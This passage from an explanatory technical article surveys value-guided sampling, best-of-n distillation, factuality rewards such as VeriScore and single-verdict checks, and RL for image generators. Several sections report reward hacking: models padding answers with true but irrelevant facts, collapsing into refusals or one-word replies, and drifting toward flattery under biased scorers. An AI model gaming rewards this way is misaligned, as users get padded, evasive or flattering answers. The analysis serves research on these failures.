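| Toxic stories | Forward | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.32 |
| One-star reviews | Reverse | 0.55 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| One-star reviews | Forward | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Infilling | Reverse | 23.93 | 13.27 | 19.37 |
| Infilling | Forward | 8.87 | 4.90 | 14.07 |

The twisted model came closest on reviews, and DPG came closest on infilling. The results for toxic stories were mixed. All three methods sample from locally normalized distributions, so the differences come from how each learned to look ahead.

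In *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) evaluate candidate tokens without training a value network. For each token, they sketch one possible continuation, score it, and use the scorer's gradient to estimate how similar continuations would score. They report that the resulting text had the desired tone or topic more than 95% of the time, with no loss of fluency.

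### Small errors and backtracking

Steering one token at a time without resampling is sensitive to small errors in the value estimates. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model that writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* at random and has to avoid *c*. The correct sampler writes *a* and *b* equally often. If the value estimate is 10% too high whenever the last letter is an *a*, the steered model writes *a* 52.4% of the time. This difference is hard to notice over 100 letters, but over 10,000 the number of *a*'s would hardly ever fall within the correct sampler's usual range.

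Their method, VGB, lets the sampler erase tokens. At each step it may add a token or delete the last one. The weight for adding a token is the model's probability for that token times the estimated value of the new prefix, and the weight for deleting is the estimated value of the current prefix. Deletion becomes more likely when the current prefix's value is too high compared with the values of the possible next prefixes, so the sampler tends to leave prefixes whose values were overestimated. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth and the final score is exact, the finished outputs approach the target distribution. The number of steps grows roughly with the square of the output's length, which is a million for 1,000 tokens, or with its cube in the simplest version.

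In one experiment, a small model had to write 32 tokens without the letter "e". GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's sentences more coherent than those from locally constrained decoding over a wide range of settings. In another, a model wrote test cases for a Python function. VGB had an error of 69.8 in the distribution of test lengths, compared with 92.2 for one-way steering, but VGB did no better at matching the types of data in the tests. To save time, the experiments stopped at the first finished output, a shortcut the proof doesn't cover.

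Errors don't build up with length in this way if the value estimates are consistent, meaning that each prefix's value equals the average value of its extensions under the reference model. Dividing a trained policy's probability for a prefix by the reference model's gives an implicit value estimate. Local normalization is an advantage here because it makes the policy's next-token probabilities sum to one, which guarantees that these estimates are consistent. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains why implicit estimates have seemed to guide generation better than explicit ones, although the implicit ones may be harder to learn.

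The table compares the methods.

| Method | Work for one answer | When it matches its target | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally constrained decoding | 1.08 times the usual time | If all allowed tokens are equally likely to lead to a valid output | Fewer invalid outputs |
| P-GCD with SMC | 3 to 10 times the usual time per token, for each particle | With unlimited particles | 71.6% of function calls correct, against 69.7% with filtering |
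| Best-of-n | n complete answers | For some β, if rewards are pass or fail | Wins at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons |
| Residual energy-based model | Several complete answers | With unlimited samples | Lower perplexity, and human judges preferred the text |
| Twisted SMC | Several partial answers and a value network | With unlimited particles | Closer to the target than PPO on reviews |
| VGB | Steps that grow with the square of the length or faster | With unlimited steps and an exact final score | More coherent text than filtering |

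### Training the model on the selected outputs

If selecting among a model's outputs improves them, the model has not learned the preference, but this doesn't prove that it can't. The selected outputs follow a distribution over whole texts, which next-token probabilities can represent by the chain rule. A developer can therefore train the model on the selected outputs with ordinary next-token training, which minimizes the forward KL from the best-of-n distribution. The resulting model needs only one sample per answer. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs to train Llama 2, and that several later papers develop the idea, which researchers call best-of-n distillation.

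*InfAlign* (2024) compares targets for such training mathematically. Best-of-n distillation corresponds to the reward log F(y), and its win rate against the reference model is nearly the highest possible for a given divergence. If the developer will also run best-of-2 or best-of-4 on the trained model, a reward that rises steeply for the very best answers works better than log F(y), because selection can discard the weaker answers.

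Wang, Che and colleagues (2022), in *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better*, train a language model to score whole sequences itself, without a separate scorer. Adding the same constant to every raw score at a step leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so the overall level of the scores can carry other information. Their method, E-ARM, uses the raw scores as an energy and trains them by contrasting real text with the model's own samples. They report better results than comparable baselines in language modelling, translation and image generation.

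In the summarization experiment by Swamy and colleagues, a policy that had already learned from human comparisons improved when it was trained on summaries ranked by a reward model that had learned from the same comparisons. The local model could therefore learn at least part of what a whole-output scorer could add.

Distillation can only train a model on answers that selection finds. If the reference model meets a condition once in a million attempts, picking the best of 16 answers will almost never produce an example to learn from. A model that doesn't improve after such training may have lacked examples, so its failure wouldn't show that next-token probabilities can't express the preference.

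## How well has whole-output training worked for honesty and image quality?

Rewards for whole answers have taught language models to make fewer false claims and to admit ignorance more often. The experiments provide less evidence about honesty more broadly, because their rewards are based on checking facts and would not penalize a misleading omission. Researchers also train image generators on one score per finished picture, but there is less evidence of how well this works.

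### True sentences in a dishonest answer

The used-car answer misleads by omitting the failed June inspection. Emphasis can mislead too, for instance if the seller mentions the failed inspection in half a sentence between two paragraphs about the new tyres. An answer's overall confidence can also mislead, even though each claim may be reasonable to make. If ten independent claims are each 90% likely to be true, there is only a 35% chance that all ten are, so it would be overconfident to promise that the whole answer is correct.

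Most of this research trains for factuality, which a program can check by comparing an answer with documents. Factuality differs from honesty, because the used-car answer is dishonest without containing a false claim, and an honest speaker can be wrong.

If training raises the reward but the answers get worse, the reward is flawed. If the answers are poor and the reward hardly changed, the model failed to learn it.

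### A score built from claims

VeriScore is an automatic method that extracts the checkable claims from an answer and looks for evidence for each one on the web. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta. The model reasoned before it answered, and GRPO updated it with one reward for each answer:

F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's answer, otherwise 0)

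T is the number of claims, and F is the number supported by the evidence. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and a language model judges whether the answer is better than the original. The table gives averages over six sets of questions. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported (%) | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original (%) |
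|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0 | 23.5 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 36.9 |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

Rewarding precision and detail together produced the most accurate answers, but GPT-4o ranked them last. The model had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he was an immigration attorney, then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The fault was in the reward, since training did increase both precision and detail.

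Rewarding precision often shortens answers, because one correct fact is easier to produce than fifty. Answers didn't get shorter here, even without the detail term. The 1 added to T may be part of the reason, since it gives an answer with one true claim a score of 0.5 and an answer with nine true claims a score of 0.9.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues also tried DPO, on pairs of answers that differed in precision but were similar in length. Its precision, 67.8%, was almost the same as that of GRPO with the relevance term, but GPT-4o preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. That win rate is 17 points below that of GRPO with the relevance term, but only about 6 points below that of GRPO trained on precision alone, so most of the gap probably comes from the reward rather than from DPO. No people checked these results, even though the training reward and the final evaluation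 both relied on language models as judges.

### One verdict on the whole answer

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward. A language model checks the whole answer against documents from the web, and the reward is 1 if the answer contradicts none of them and 0 otherwise.

Scoring an answer by the fraction of its claims that are correct can reward guessing. Suppose half of an answer's ten claims are true, and the model could add another that is 60% likely to be true. Adding it raises the expected fraction of true claims from 50% to 50.9%. With a single verdict, an extra claim can never raise the chance that the whole answer passes.

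The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B model with several methods. Lower is better in the table's two middle columns. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval, a general test of how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | False claims in long answers (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
| Next-token training on the most factual answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
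| DPO on factuality | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| GRPO, general quality score | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| GRPO, single verdict | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The two factuality rewards produced similar gains on long answers, but the single verdict did much less damage to general quality. On biographies, training with the single verdict cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, mainly by removing false ones, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The model trained on VeriScore increasingly made general statements that were true but not very informative.

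Next-token training and DPO used VeriScore to choose their examples, but the same network did far better when GRPO used VeriScore as its reward. The small gains from the first two methods were therefore a failure of training, since the network could represent a better policy. Chen, Asai and colleagues blame the fixed examples, which came from the original model and still contained errors. The general quality score failed because a model could do well on it without being accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

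The table's comparison of VeriScore with the single verdict needs two qualifications. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept general quality up by adding a relevance term to their claim-based score, so the loss on AlpacaEval may not be inherent in counting claims. Chen, Asai and colleagues also planned to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which makes stable scores on those benchmarks less surprising. But they did test some designs between the two, and found that turning VeriScore into a yes-or-no reward still lowered quality, as did replacing the single verdict with a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker. The single verdict's advantage seems to depend on both judging the whole answer and setting a strict pass mark.

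Rewarding only error-free answers can push a model toward short ones. Suppose the reference model writes long answers 90% of the time and short ones 10% of the time, and that 10% of the long answers and 90% of the short ones contain no errors. A model that learned the KL-regularized target perfectly would raise its share of short answers from 10% to 19% with β = 1, and to 50% with a very small β. In the experiments, a β of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and tripling it prevented this.

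Neither reward would detect the omission in the used-car answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts, prepared in advance for each question, with a preference score and a length penalty. A checklist could in principle expose the omission if it included the failed inspection.

### When guessing pays

When a model doesn't know an answer, the grading determines whether guessing or admitting it scores higher. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai and colleagues, reviews influential benchmarks and finds that nearly all of them give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". The one exception, WildBench, gives minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs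 at Scale* (2025) says that even on WildBench, "I don't know" can score below an answer with small fabrications. It adds that human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers, and that reward models inherit this preference.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods. One of them, KnowRL, gives a model 2 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns 2p − (1 − p) points on average, so the model does better to answer than to decline only when p is above 2/3.

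| Grading | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering scores higher when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most benchmarks | 1 | 0 | 0 | there is any chance of being right |
| KnowRL | 2 | −1 | 1 | the chance is above 2/3 |
| Single verdict (Chen, Asai and colleagues) | 1 | 0 | 1 | never |

Under the last row, a model could earn the full reward by declining every question. The divergence penalty keeps it answering by penalizing it for giving up correct answers that the original model would have given. On PopQA, a set of questions about less well-known facts, the trained model declined 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told to answer everything, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not erased its knowledge.

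This is good evidence that the model learned something about the limits of its own knowledge. It also points to a gap between any real model and the target, which moves probability from wrong answers to right ones as well as to "I don't know". On a new question, a model that never learned the fact can't find the right answer, with or without global normalization, so it can only become more likely to decline.

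### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm, measures guessing with the AA-Omniscience test. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined. The table combines figures from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

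| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 50 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59 |

These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, which include those it declined. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly, so a hallucination rate of 11% means it gave wrong answers to about 5% and declined about 37%. Gemini 4 Argon gave wrong answers to about 2%, but it got only 48% right.

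Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% to 51% with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose modestly. These figures predate an update to the question set. Developers change many things between releases, so we can't tell from the figures which kind of training reduced guessing, or whether normalization had any effect.

The November article also includes a rare measurement of omission. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a test of questions about computer code because it more often left out key facts. These omissions aren't necessarily dishonest, but checking only the claims in an answer would miss them.

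### Do the gains hold up?

Amatya and colleagues could not fully reproduce any of the five factuality methods. They then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and tested it on common benchmarks. With two minor exceptions, none of the methods significantly improved on the original model.

One exception was a method called FAITH, but it was hardly a success. On biographies, 37.4% of its claims were supported, compared with 35.1% for the untrained model, but it made only 0.6 claims per answer, down from 27.6. Its training used short factual questions with brief model answers, and the trained model often replied to requests for long answers with a single word. KnowRL had a related problem, collapsing into refusing questions when trained with the published learning rate. For a model that rarely knows the answer, refusing is close to the best strategy under KnowRL's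 reward, because answering increases the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 2/3.

The result for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues was more ambiguous. They reported that the share of supported claims in biographies rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while in the reproduction it rose from 35.8% to 36.9%. But the reproduction used a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters. The model did not learn the reward, which stayed flat, so we can't tell from this run whether the full training works.

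Amatya and colleagues found that this reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in a biography. Such claims appeared in 36% of the retrained model's biographies, but they were at least as common with the other methods that produced long answers. The reward therefore fails to discourage this padding, but may not have caused it.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the measurements. When the researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims less than half the time. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 points. Two people labelled 300 claims, and where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A reward based on it therefore often withholds credit for true claims, probably most often when they are hard to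 look up. This could push a model towards safe generalities, as Chen, Asai and colleagues observed. Their single verdict penalizes only contradictions, which avoids this problem but lets through fabricated details that no document mentions.

Amatya and colleagues did not test the single verdict and trained each method only once. Their study is a reason to distrust the size of published gains, but it doesn't show that whole-answer rewards can't work.

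### Drawing a picture in tokens

An autoregressive image generator represents a picture as a grid of tokens, each standing for a small patch, and usually produces them row by row. A 24-by-24 grid has 576 tokens. A second network then turns the finished grid into pixels.

Composition depends on how the patches of an image fit together. If the prompt is for a lighthouse and the model puts the top of the tower halfway down the picture, the base may fall outside the frame. The model has to allow for the tower's height before drawing any of it. Aesthetic qualities such as balance also depend on how distant parts of the picture relate to each other.

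The usual training therefore scores only the finished picture. In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026), the model samples every token, the decoder turns the tokens into a picture, and a scorer gives the picture one number, which GRPO uses as the reward. *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis* (2026) explains that every token in the picture then receives the same advantage, as in text.

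*VAR RL Done Right* (2026) summarizes three systems from 2025 that applied reinforcement learning to row-by-row generators. AR-GRPO added GRPO directly to the sampling process, and SimpleAR combined reinforcement learning with the rest of training to improve overall quality. T2I-R1 used reinforcement learning to improve the model's reasoning about the prompt, so that the image matches the prompt better.

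*Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compares DPO with GRPO on identical training data. DPO scored 11.53% higher on average on T2I-CompBench, an automatic test of whether pictures combine objects and their properties as described in the prompt. GRPO generalized better to prompts unlike those in training. Both methods train locally normalized models, so normalization can't explain either result. DPO's lead on familiar prompts is the reverse of what Chen, Asai and colleagues found for factuality, where GRPO was well ahead. Which method does better evidently depends on the task and the data.

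Several later papers address problems with learning the reward. *STAGE* (2025) attributes instability to redundant updates that disturb what the model has already learned about pictures. It gives tokens different weights and adds a reward based on the model's uncertainty. To encourage variety, the paper on instance- and distribution-level rewards also scores the set of pictures the model produces, much as energy-based fine-tuning does for text. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) questions the usual KL penalty and notes that earlier work on these generators adopted it without trying other measures of divergence.

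*VAR RL Done Right* studies generators that draw a coarse version of the picture first and then finer ones, producing all the tokens of each version in parallel. This restricts what the model can represent in one step, because tokens drawn at the same time can't depend on one another. If their values need to be coordinated, a coarser version has to settle that choice beforehand. A generator that draws tokens one at a time doesn't have this restriction.

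### When the picture scorer is wrong

Small biases in a scorer can have large effects. Suppose people like muted and vivid versions of a picture equally, but the scorer rates vivid ones 0.2 higher. If the reference model draws both equally often and β is 0.05, the target makes vivid pictures about 55 times as likely as muted ones, or 98% of the total. A generator that learned this reward perfectly would oversaturate almost everything. A reward model that scores flattery slightly too high would affect a chatbot in the same way.

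Researchers can make the score more specific by splitting it into questions. *Visual Jev Rewards* (2026) has GPT-5.4 break each request into separate questions before training. A second model answers them for every new picture, and the method combines the answers into one reward. This should make it harder for a merely attractive picture to earn a high score. But the method has the same weakness as counting claims, because a picture can do well on every question and still contain an extra arm or shadows that fall in conflicting directions if no question covers them.

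Automatic tests like T2I-CompBench can't settle whether a reward has this kind of flaw, because they may miss the same errors as the scorer. Settling it requires ratings from people who don't know which model made each picture.

### Diffusion models get one reward too

Diffusion models, by contrast, start with random noise and remove a little of it from the whole picture at every step, so they can still adjust a badly placed tower later. We might expect this to make whole-picture preferences much easier to learn.

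Revising the whole picture at every step helps with repairs, but it doesn't make a model globally normalized. The scorer still rates only the final picture, so training has to assign credit among the steps. *VAR RL Done Right* notes that researchers have applied versions of GRPO to flow-based generators, close relatives of diffusion models. When such a model samples each step at random, it draws from a distribution that is normalized for that step alone. The probability of the whole series of steps is a product, as it is for a sentence, and the right choice at each step depends on the soft value of the unfinished picture.

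Generating images as tokens has an advantage for preference training. An autoregressive generator can compute the exact probability of a finished grid of tokens by multiplying its next-token probabilities, so DPO applies to it directly, as *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* points out. A diffusion model can reach the same picture through many series of steps. The picture's exact probability is a sum over all of them, so DPO needs an approximation. The probability of a language model's output is a similar sum when its reasoning tokens don't count as part of the output.

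In 2025, *STAGE* still described autoregressive image generators as behind diffusion models. That gap is weak evidence about normalization, because the two kinds of model also differ in how they encode images, and often in size and training data.
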